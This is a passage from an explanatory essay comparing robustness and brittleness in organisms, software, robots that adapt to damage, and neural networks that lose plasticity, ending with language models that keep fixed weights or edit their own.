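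Developmental biologists also have a more ordinary explanation of where a planarian grows its head. A family of signalling proteins called Wnt is active at the tail end and suppresses head growth there. If researchers switch off one gene in this pathway, a head grows at both ends. With this explanation, biologists can name the molecules involved and make predictions without mentioning goals. It does not easily explain the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads, but a lasting pattern of voltages is also a physical mechanism, which biologists can study without calling it a goal.

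Levin's reply is mainly practical. He argues that talk of goals would be justified by the treatments it led to, for example if a surgeon could change the stored plan and let the tissue do the rest, without directing every cell. This standard is reasonable, but few results meet it so far. The 2026 barium study does not settle the matter either. Kapsetaki and colleagues describe the worms as capable of "transcriptional problem-solving", or solving problems by changing gene activity, but they also suggest that the response may be "intrinsically encoded". Finding one main solution in 12 survivors is compatible with both descriptions. Nearly all the direct evidence on barium worms and grafted eyes comes from Levin's own laboratory, and experiments by other groups would help more than further argument about words.

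The two-headed worms are an awkward example of adaptability. In dependability engineering terms, the drug left an error in the worm's stored plan. The error did no harm until the worm was next cut, when the repair process turned it into a second head.

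## Organisms and software compared by measurement

The worms that grew new heads in barium and the day-long failure of Microsoft's email are memorable because they were remarkable, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens. A fairer comparison would be to damage many organisms and many programs in similar ways and count the failures. Nobody has done quite that, but researchers have compared the control networks of a bacterium and an operating system, and have damaged yeast and computer programs one piece at a time.

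### A bacterium and an operating system

Koon-Kiu Yan, Mark Gerstein and colleagues at Yale University compared the gut bacterium *E. coli* with Linux, the operating system on most servers, in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010). For the bacterium, they drew an arrow from one gene to another if the first controls whether the second is active. For Linux, they drew what programmers name a call graph, with an arrow from one function (a named piece of code that does a particular job) to another if the first calls the second, meaning that it runs the second to do part of its work.

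The researchers sorted both networks into three levels. Master regulators control other parts and have nothing above them, middle managers have parts both above and below them, and workhorses control nothing. *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) reports that over 80% of the 12,391 Linux functions were in the upper two levels, compared with less than 5% of *E. coli*'s genes. Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows* gives 10% for the bacterium, perhaps because one figure is a share of all its genes and the other only of those with known connections. Either way, the bacterium has a few controllers and many specialised workhorses, while in Linux many controllers share a few all-purpose workhorses. If a module is defined as a master regulator plus everything below it, 80% of Linux modules overlap, compared with 5% in *E. coli*.

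Suppose a payroll system performs 100 tasks that involve reading a date, and programmers write a separate date routine for each. If each routine has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, one task will fail on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If all the tasks share a single routine, the average is still one failed task, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The shared routine takes a hundredth of the work to write, and the system is much more likely to be free of faults. But the system is also more brittle, because a serious fault in the shared routine makes every task fail.

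Sharing routines also reduces repair work, since one correction reaches every task that uses the routine. Gerstein compares the shared routines to busy city streets, where engineers concentrate their work. But he says in *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010) that "even simple updates to a generic routine can be very disruptive".

Evolution has no engineers to maintain the parts that many others depend on. Mutations are random, and one that damages such a part is likely to kill the cell. *E. coli*'s workhorse genes are the oldest in its network and have changed little, whereas programmers have heavily rewritten the old functions in Linux. Yan and colleagues conclude that the bacterium's network reflects selection for robustness, and that the Linux network reflects the savings from reusing code. But they measured only the layout of the two networks and how fast their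 parts changed, not how often either system failed.

### Objections to the comparison

The arrows mean different things in the two networks. A Linux function cannot finish its job if a function it calls is broken, so damage travels up from the workhorses. In a cell, damage can travel down, because losing a master regulator may leave the genes below it switched off. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020) therefore reversed the software arrows in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, a study of a version of Linux that comes with thousands of separate programs, or packages. Their arrows run from each package to the packages that need it. This puts the all-purpose parts at the top in both systems, and much of the contrast disappears. The middle level still differs, because over 85% of the genes in the networks they examined control nothing, while Debian has a growing number of packages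 that need some packages and are needed by others.

Cells also share machinery that a map of gene switches leaves out. Ribosomes assemble all of *E. coli*'s proteins, so they are as generic as any routine in Linux. The switches themselves can also have a shared core. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* describes such cores as robust, because several paths connect their parts, but fragile if a strong enough disturbance hits the core itself. Pang and Maslov (2013) found the same statistical pattern of component use in about 500 bacterial species and over two million Linux computers, where some components were nearly everywhere and most were rare.

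The analogy has other limits. Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, points out that computers do not make computers, whereas a bacterium has to rebuild its own machinery every time it divides. *E. coli* is also a very simple organism. A typical human gene has many switches, so Zimmer suspects that the human network may look more like Linux once biologists have mapped it. Linux has also changed since 2010, so the proportions measured then may no longer hold. The Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) counted 259,939 functions in the Linux core in January 2026, but comparing this total with the 2010 one doesn't give a growth rate because the counting methods differ.

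Villegas and colleagues also simulated damage by removing a random package from Debian, along with every package that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and calculating what fraction of the system stopped working. Over 14 releases up to 2019, the average fraction fell even though packages reused one another more. Some of this fall is due to growth. A cascade of 50 packages disables about a tenth of the first release, which had 486, but only a thousandth of a release with 50,000. The researchers also think that most of the reuse happened within clusters of related packages, which would keep damage local. *Evolution of a modular software network* (2011), an earlier study of Debian, supports this explanation. In its simulations of random installation, more packages worked when the network had clearer clusters.

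The sizes of cascades in recent Debian releases follow nearly the same pattern as those in experiments that silence single genes. In both, a cascade 100 times as large is roughly 1,000 times as rare. On this measure, software and cells are much more alike than the 2010 comparison suggests. But a simulation that only removes packages would miss failures like the one that brought down Cloudflare's network in 2025, which was caused by a file that was present and readable but too big.

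### Deleted genes and scrambled code

Around the year 2000, an international consortium deleted nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast, one gene per strain. About four in five genes were dispensable in a rich medium, which supplies sugar and most of what a cell would otherwise have to make. Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues then put the strains through more than a thousand tests with drugs and other stresses. In 2008 they reported that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one test, so most of the genes that yeast can do without in a rich medium affect its growth under other conditions.

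In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested 22 computer programs by making one random change at a time. They copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or instructions in the compiled version, and then ran each program's own tests. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. This is surprising if one expects a single wrong character to stop a program.

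Weak tests explain part of this result. One set ran less than 1% of its program's statements. The researchers only changed code that the tests ran, but a test can run a line without checking what it does. The share of changes that passed the tests was lower with better tests, falling from 43.7% for ordinary software to 29.8% for a group of programs with thousands of carefully designed tests each, and 26.7% for simple sorting programs whose tests covered every line. About a quarter of the changes therefore seem to be harmless even with good tests.

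The researchers examined 35 harmless changes to one of the sorting programs by hand, and all 35 versions still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed an internal value without affecting the result, and six did unnecessary work. In a program that sorts the left half of a list and then the right half, for example, swapping the two steps doesn't change the result. Harmless changes can also accumulate. Starting from one short sorting program, Schulte and colleagues bred versions that were 250 changes away from the original and still passed its tests.

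A few changes were even useful. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each program without targeting the bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant passed a test that the original failed because of the bug. Passing one extra test is weak evidence of a repair, but the result fits the familiar idea in biology that mutations with no effect now may matter when conditions change.

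Yeast's 80% and software's 37% come from different kinds of experiment, so they don't show that yeast tolerates damage better. The yeast experiments removed whole genes, while the software experiments altered single statements, which is more like changing one letter of a gene. The yeast experiments also deleted genes that yeast may not use at all in a rich medium, whereas the software experiments left unused code alone. The results also depend heavily on how strict the test is, and growing in a dish is a much easier test to pass than giving the right output every time.

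| Change | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One yeast gene deleted | Still grows in a rich medium | about 80% |
| One yeast gene deleted | No effect on growth in over 1,000 tests | about 3% |
| One change to a sorting program | Compiles and runs without crashing | 85% |
| One change to a sorting program | Passes every sorting test | 26–27% |

The yeast and the sorting program look equally tough by an easy standard, and neither looks tough by a hard one. Schulte and colleagues cite an older study in which almost 40% of yeast deletions had no detectable effect on fitness. That is close to their own average for software, but they think it is too early to draw conclusions from such comparisons.

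Surviving damage to one's own parts is also different from coping with a changed environment, and brittleness usually means failing at the second. Some biologists think that cells tolerate lost genes as a by-product of having to live in many environments. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* tested this with models of the metabolism of 489 bacteria and fungi, by working out which combinations of lost genes would disable each one. The modelled cells that could grow in more environments were no better at surviving the losses. Similarly, the figure for software doesn't show that a program can handle unexpected input. A payroll program may halt at a blank date even if a third of its instructions can be changed harmlessly.

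### Robust yet fragile

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that anything optimised for a particular set of hazards, by design or by natural selection, becomes robust to those hazards and very sensitive to others. If they are right, we should expect to find robustness and brittleness together in organisms as well as machines.

Carlson and Doyle's model is a forest on a square grid. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The goal is a high yield, meaning as many trees as possible left afterwards. Scattering trees at random works up to a density of about 59%. In a denser forest, most of the trees are connected, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. A planner who knows where sparks are likely to land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks,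 mostly in the risky areas. Carlson and Doyle got yields above 90% this way on a 32-by-32 grid.

The planned forest has weaknesses that the random one lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. The planner put few firebreaks in the safe areas, so those areas contain the largest blocks of trees. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones.

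A smaller example makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose there are two hazards, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one unit of protection to divide between them. The expected loss from each hazard is its probability divided by its protection, so if the common hazard gets x,

loss = 0.9 / x + 0.1 / (1 − x)

The loss is smallest when protection is proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, here 3 to 1. The common hazard then gets 0.75 of the protection and the rare one 0.25, for a loss of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. An equal split would lose 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, so optimising reduces the loss by a fifth. If the two probabilities later swap, the optimised design loses 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25, or about 3.7, while the equal split still loses 2.0.

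The optimised design is the better choice if the chance of a swap is below about 19%, so somebody who chose it and was then unlucky did not necessarily make a mistake. A hazard that the designer never thought of is worse. It gets no protection, and because the loss is calculated by dividing by the amount of protection, the loss is unlimited.

Designers can protect a system against changes like these by settling for less than the peak yield, which Carlson and Doyle describe as a common engineering practice. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a later analysis of the forest model, shows that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust than one that maximises the average yield. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove a related trade-off for networks in which effects add up, in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*. Large networks of this type cannot be both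 as robust as possible to changes in their connections and as efficient as possible at responding to signals.

Like Woods's theory of outages, this theory explains why weak spots exist better than it predicts where they are. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tried to locate weak spots in advance. They varied the settings of three computer models of the cycle by which cells grow and divide, and looked for steps where small changes had large effects. Some of these steps were targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. This is encouraging, but some overlap was to be expected because drug developers look for steps that dividing cells cannot do without.

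### Brittle organisms

Living things have many weaknesses. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but the ancestors of humans lost a gene needed for the last step. The loss presumably did little harm because they ate so much fruit, and selection does not preserve a defense against a shortage that hardly ever occurs. When sailors began to spend months at sea on biscuit and salted meat, their gums bled, old wounds opened, and many died.

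Some of the body's worst failures come from its own defences. In a severe peanut allergy, the immune system responds to a trace of harmless protein, and the response can close the airways within minutes. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. No other hormone can replace insulin in lowering blood sugar, and before insulin injections were available, patients usually died within a year or two. Both conditions resemble failures of a software error handler, the first triggered by a harmless input and the second directed at a component with no backup.

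About one person in five develops cancer. A cell usually needs several mutations to escape the controls on its growth, which is good protection for a body with tens of trillions of cells. But once a tumour is growing, healthy repair systems help it. Cells that are short of oxygen release signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them. Sussman rightly praises this mechanism because it lets a wound heal without a central plan of where the vessels should go, but it also supplies tumours with blood. Most cancers also appear late in life, after people have had their children, so natural selection has only weakly favoured stronger protection.

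Unfamiliar surroundings can mislead a healthy animal too. In 1983 the entomologists Daryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The males ignored nearby females and kept trying even when ants attacked them. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that led an animal's ancestors to a good choice now leads it to a bad one. In another, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now often a road with street lights.

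Like the worms in barium, these animals had met something new to their species, but their inherited response made things worse. The robot policy that reached for the soup regardless of the instruction made a similar mistake, because in training the scene alone had always been enough to identify the task. Nobody knows whether traps or successful adaptations are more common when an animal meets something new. Biologists publish the striking cases of both, and a species that fails completely may die out before anyone studies it.

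### Why engineers make machines stop

Engineers have often made machines brittle on purpose. In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers, observed that organisms are built to make errors as harmless as possible, so they can carry on and recover in their own time. Engineers instead make errors as conspicuous as possible, so that somebody can step in at once. He thought they had good reason to, because a machine that has begun to go wrong rarely corrects itself, and several faults at once are much harder to find than one.

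The arithmetic of fault-finding supports him. If one of 1,024 parts is broken, a technician can find it in ten tests by testing half of the parts, then half of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This method relies on only one part being broken. If the machine has run for a week with a bad part that has damaged several others, both halves may fail and the method no longer works.

Software has the same problem in a worse form, because a wrong value can spread far from where it started. If the payroll program had replaced the blank start date with a default of 1 January 1900, it would have run to the end, and the new employee might have received more than a century of back pay. Somebody would have noticed that, but a default of the first of last month would have caused a smaller error that was much harder to find. Halting at the blank left 4,000 people unpaid, but it meant the programmers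 knew exactly which record and line of code to check.

This is a strong argument for stopping while a program is still in development, when its only users are the people trying to fix it. The argument is weaker once other people depend on the program, but engineers often release programs that still stop on errors. Martin Rinard and colleagues developed the opposite approach, failure-oblivious computing, in which a program that tries to use memory outside the permitted area ignores the error and continues. This can work well for a web server, where each request is separate and a wrong answer to one does little harm to the next, but it would be alarming in a bank's software.

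### Correctness and its critics

Sussman blames some of the brittleness on how computer scientists think about correctness. They learn to specify exactly what each part should do and, ideally, to prove that it does it. Proofs are easier for specialised parts in narrow circumstances, which encourages programmers to make every part as specialised as they can. His counterexample is an autopilot, which should still try to fly an aircraft after damage that its designers never considered, even though they have proved nothing about how to fly it in that condition.

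He considers proofs essential for critical parts, but objects to a rule that a method may be used only where somebody has proved that it works. He would rather build programs from parts that accept a much wider range of inputs than they are expected to need and produce a narrower range of outputs. Digital circuits already do this with voltages. A circuit might accept anything from 2 to 5 volts as a "1" but send out at least 2.4, so each stage strengthens a slightly weak signal instead of letting it get steadily worse.

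It is harder to do this with meanings than with voltages, and a tolerant part can hide an error instead of removing it. Web browsers, for example, have always accepted badly written pages and inferred what the author meant. Authors came to rely on this, so every new browser had to imitate the mistakes of the old ones, and attackers found ways to exploit the differences between browsers.

Sussman also points out that the human genome holds about a gigabyte of information, far less than the specification of a major operating system, yet is enough to build a person. This comparison overstates what the genome does alone, because it works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it and, as Sussman acknowledges, the person then needs years of learning. But he is probably right that parts that can adjust to fit together need much less specification than parts that must match exactly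 from the start.

Gabriel and Goldman, two researchers at Sun Microsystems, attribute software's brittleness to the way companies deliver it. In *Conscientious Software*, they compare this to manufacturing, in which a factory finishes a product, ships it and does nothing more to keep it working. When something goes wrong, users can only hope that the next version will be better. Programs also tend to reject anything that doesn't exactly match what they were written to accept. Gabriel and Goldman remark that the designers of such strict interfaces seem more interested in punishing simple mistakes than in getting something to run.

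They would separate the code that does the work from the code that keeps the system running. Their best example is garbage collection, which began with the programming language Lisp. When John McCarthy was designing Lisp in 1958, he didn't want to clutter his programs with instructions for releasing memory they had finished using. Leaving those instructions out is technically a fault, because the program will eventually run out of memory. The first people to implement Lisp let that happen, then used a separate routine to find everything the program could no longer reach and make that memory available again. Most popular languages now have garbage collection. Like the recovery code in crash-only software, it runs often enough for its own defects to show up, and it works for every program, whatever the program is for.

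It is less clear how far the example extends. A garbage collector can determine with certainty that a program can no longer reach a piece of memory, but a payroll program has no comparable test for a wrong salary. Gabriel and Goldman cite Rinard's useful distinction between forgiving and unforgiving regions of a program. In a video player, an error in the code that draws the picture causes a brief smudge, but an error in the code that finds the picture data can stop the video. It makes sense to tolerate errors in the forgiving regions and concentrate testing on the unforgiving ones.

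The factory model has also changed since they wrote. Many companies now update their software every day. The people at the factory can respond to a problem much faster, but they can also cause one everywhere at once, as Cloudflare's engineers did.

### The price of spare capacity

Yan told Live Science that an operating system organised more like a bacterium might crash less but would be less cost-effective, and that cost-effectiveness is largely "what software engineers care about". Some protection is cheap, however. If three copies of a part decide by majority vote, the system still works when one copy fails. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.03%. This makes failure about thirty times less likely for three times the price, which is why spacecraft and aircraft carry triplicate hardware. Using a separate design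 for each copy also gives some protection against shared design faults, but it costs far more.

Whether a backup is worth buying depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a serious outage happens once in ten years and costs a company $2 million, while a backup of a different design costs $300,000 a year. The backup would save the company at most $200,000 a year on average, so the company sensibly does without it. But if the outage also costs customers $5 million that they cannot claim back, the backup would save $700,000 a year in total. That is more than its price, but the company would still lose money by buying it.

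Natural selection also produces trade-offs of this kind, as the lost vitamin C gene suggests. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations lose their eyes, which take a lot of energy to grow and maintain. People have two kidneys but only one heart. However, an animal bears the full consequences of its own failures, so one that lacks something it needs tends to leave fewer descendants, whereas a software company can leave out something its products need and still do very well for years.

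## Machines that adapt after damage, and networks that stop learning

The yeast strains and sorting programs did not have to learn anything to survive damage, but a robot that loses a leg has to find a new way to walk. Robots first managed this about twenty years ago, and some now do it in seconds. But most of the neural networks that control robots stop learning before deployment, and networks that keep learning for a long time tend to get worse at learning.

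### A six-legged robot with a map of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot in several ways and left it to find a new gait. The robot had 18 motors and a depth camera that measured its speed. Thirty-six numbers defined each gait, setting how far each joint swung, when, and for how much of each cycle. Searching so many combinations on a real robot would take far too long, so the researchers did most of the searching beforehand in a simulation of the undamaged robot.

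They classified gaits by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 possible types. The program began with random gaits and kept the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, changed it slightly at random, simulated the new gait and kept it if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds. Some of them hardly used one of the legs, which is how a robot needs to walk when that leg is broken.

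When the robot's speed drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the real speed and corrects its predictions. The correction relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes that similar gaits perform similarly. After one trial, ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for any gait is

its simulated speed + k × (measured speed − simulated speed of the gait tried)

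where k is 1 for the gait just tried and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the first gait reaches 0.30 metres per second in simulation but only 0.05 on the robot because a leg is missing. For a similar gait, with k = 0.8, the predicted speed drops from 0.28 to 0.08. For a gait that hardly uses the missing leg, with k = 0.1, it drops only from 0.26 to 0.235. One trial has ruled out a whole family of gaits, and the robot moves on to a different family. It also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The search ends when a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait. If the robot reaches 0.22 and the best prediction is 0.24, it stops.

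The table compares the gaits the robot found with a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The median search on the damaged robot took 66 seconds and eight trials, though one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The same method let a robot arm with stuck or misaligned joints reach its target, usually within 30 seconds. When the researchers ran the statistical search directly on the 36 numbers, without the map, it did not find a working gait.

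*Map-based Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that each stored gait repeats a fixed pattern, so the robot cannot change its step when its sensors detect an obstacle. Trial and error also requires a robot that can fail several times without serious consequences.

### A robot that inferred its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University experimented with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the readings. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement and used the result to improve the models. After 16 rounds it used the best model to work out a gait in simulation, then walked.

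When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and worked out a new gait. With the same amount of computing, it built better models by choosing the most informative movements than by moving at random.

Bongard's robot diagnosed its damage, while Cully's robot only found out which gaits still worked. A diagnosis is useful for more than walking, since a robot with an accurate model of its body can also plan how to turn or climb. But a robot can only diagnose damage that its models can represent. After the injury, Bongard's robot considered changes in the size of its parts but not in how they were connected. Such a model could not have represented a stuck motor, whereas Cully's robot could walk with an unpowered leg without representing the cause.

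### How much was prepared in advance

Nobody had programmed Cully's robot to respond to a missing leg, and the simulation contained only an undamaged robot. But the map already contained the gait it ended up with, so the robot selected a gait after the damage rather than inventing one. The designers had also decided how to classify gaits and set speed as the goal.

Insects seem to rely on preparation at least as much. Stick insects that lose a leg mostly fall back on walking patterns they could already use. When intact, they use a tripod pattern, which moves three legs at a time, and a tetrapod pattern, which keeps at least four on the ground. According to *Effects of functional decoupling of a leg*, those that lose a leg almost always walk with the tetrapod pattern or one that moves a single leg at a time, if they can coordinate their steps at all.

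They may not need to search for it either. *Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles*, a study of crickets, explains that networks of nerve cells throughout the insect's thorax help coordinate its legs. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* describes a similar program, in which each leg influences the others through a few fixed rules. It can cope with the loss of up to two legs, and needs an extra rule only if a middle leg is missing. The robot controller in *A Minimal Model Describing Hexapedal Interlimb Coordination* adjusts each leg's timing to the load on that leg, and it also adapted to the loss of two legs.

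Losing a leg is not new to insects, since many shed one to escape a predator. A dog probably does more learning, but its ancestors also had leg injuries. The larger difference is that the robot's preparation covered fewer tasks. Cully's map was for walking fast, and the researchers would have needed to build others for turning or getting up. A three-legged dog relearns all of these, as well as jumping onto a sofa.

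### Walking controllers in 2025 and 2026

Newer robots adapt without stopping to test one gait after another. Engineers train their neural network controllers in simulation on many bodies or kinds of damage. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one network on 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The network receives no description of the body it controls, so it infers how the body moves from a record of recent commands and joint readings. That record can go back about 18 seconds, compared with a few tenths of a second in earlier controllers.

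The researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot as it walked. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds, although none of the robots used in training had three legs. After they cut off the lower part of each leg, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. A two-legged version without ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third, because its memory carried over between attempts.

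These are the best examples here of a machine coping with a body it wasn't trained on, but they are demonstrations, with no count of how often the robots failed. In more systematic simulated tests, the network controlled ten robot designs absent from its training. The robots covered on average 96% of the distance to a goal, compared with 99% when each had a controller trained specifically for it. Training the network took 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot.

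*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a real robot failed. The controller has two parts. One estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk from the last 0.4 seconds of movement, and the other uses those estimates to control how the robot walks. The researchers tested it on a 15.7-kilogram robot, with ten trials for each change to the robot's body.

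| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 |

The estimates clearly help. But the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes stable walking despite "a fully locked leg", because the robot failed seven times in ten with a leg that could still move a little. Its training had also included restricted joints and loads of up to seven kilograms.

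Heavier robots have less room for quick corrections. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a 68-kilogram robot by cutting the power to a random joint at a random moment in simulation. The controller can change how often the robot steps. If a knee loses power, the robot often switches to walking on three legs, but if a hip motor loses power, it can still use the leg for support. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs of a size it had not trained on. The real robot kept walking after a rear knee lost power, but the researchers tested it only on flat ground.

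*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) goes further by training specialised controllers for chosen failures, including the loss of both hind legs, after which the robot has to drag its body. These controllers are closer to contingency plans than to adaptation, but they may be the safer choice when engineers know which parts tend to break.

Other controllers can run robots with different bodies. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one controller on 50 robots and up to ten million variations of them, and it worked on real robots it had never controlled. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) covers robots with two, three or four legs, but its controller reads a file that describes the robot's body, and something would have to update that file if a leg broke off.

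A robot's construction can also help it adapt to damage. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes robots assembled from modules that can each sense, compute and move. When a leg breaks off, the rest of the robot keeps going, and the detached leg can roll back to it. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* adds that the team simulated breaks and lost limbs in various designs.

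### Networks that stop learning

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, and training adjusts them. The neural controllers of Liu, Li and Gravina keep their weights fixed after training. They adapt because their input includes recent sensor readings, so the same weights produce different movements after an injury. To learn something its training did not prepare it for, a network would normally have to change its weights, and doing so for a long time causes problems.

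Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks a long series of tasks. In each one, a network had to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples. The pairs came from 1,000 categories, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted inputs. Dohare and colleagues call this decline loss of plasticity.

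The effect was more dramatic in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk with a standard training method. Its walking improved for about three million time steps, then worsened sharply. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, even though the floor and the task had not changed.

Networks stop learning partly because some of their units stop contributing. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted inputs add up to less than zero. If its weights drift until this happens for every input, small changes to those weights don't affect the result, so training no longer adjusts them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Other units become too similar to one another, or their weights grow so large that ordinary training steps barely change them. A new network starts with varied random weights, and long training removes much of this variety.

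Dohare and colleagues restored it by continually resetting a few of the least useful units. Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with a low score has little effect on the next layer. The program gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb what the network already does. The program does not reset the unit again until the unit has had time to become useful. Resets are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 training steps. Networks with this method kept learning through all 5,000 picture tasks, and the simulated robot kept improving.

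This is variation and selection, as in the immune system, but on a tiny scale. Penalising large weights also preserved the networks' ability to learn in the picture tasks, so random resets are not always necessary. The experiments show that neural networks do not inevitably lose plasticity.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns to tell cats from houses, and is then trained to tell stop signs from school buses, can fail in two ways. It may lose the ability to recognise cats, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or it may be unable to learn the second task well, which is called loss of plasticity. Forgetting happens because the new task changes weights that the old task depended on, and researchers have known about it since the 1980s.

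The remedies can conflict. Protecting the weights that matter for old tasks leaves less of the network free to learn, and resetting units risks erasing something the network will need again. For example, a unit for recognising a rare emergency might have a low score because no emergency has occurred for months. Dohare and colleagues did not test how their method handles this problem. In one of their experiments, they kept training the networks on the old categories as they added new ones, so that forgetting would not affect the results.

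People are much better than neural networks at keeping old knowledge and learning new things, but they don't do either perfectly. Adults rarely lose their native language when they learn another, though they usually speak the new one with an accent.

### Language models

Dohare and colleagues used networks far smaller than current language models because a systematic study of large ones would have cost too much. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used models closer in size to current ones, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they taught a copy of each model Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned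 and discarded the copy.

At first, experience with other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently, but larger models held out longer. The researchers summarised this as

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.827

where P is the number of parameters and T is how many blocks of five billion tokens the model can take before its learning starts to decline. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For one billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier result by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after about two trillion.

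The formula is much less reliable for models hundreds of times larger than those tested. The effect was far milder than in the picture tasks, since the models could still learn Vietnamese. It also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Silent units and oversized weights became more common in many of the models, but neither consistently matched the decline, and its cause is still unknown.

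### Why deployed models keep fixed weights

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release. Dohare and colleagues explain that further training on new data tends to have either too much effect or too little. For a substantial update, developers have usually trained a new network on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Freezing also lets developers serve millions of people with one set of weights. If the model learned from each of them, it might repeat one customer's private information to another.

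Research on changing weights after release has made some progress. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues that aims to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity in models with over a billion parameters. But its test included only eight tasks, and the decline in the picture experiments took hundreds or thousands of tasks.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported that a language model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the model examined its failures on maths problems and found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that had run out of space. After it weakened this pattern, it solved about 32 more of 490 new problems, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a commentary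 on the work, adds that a model repaired a broken version of itself that the researchers had given it, and that larger models were better at this.

This network did repair itself, without an ordinary training run. But helping a model finish its answers is a narrower achievement than teaching it a new subject. A few successful edits also can't show whether, after thousands of edits, the model could still learn or would remember what it knew before.

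### What context and notes can replace

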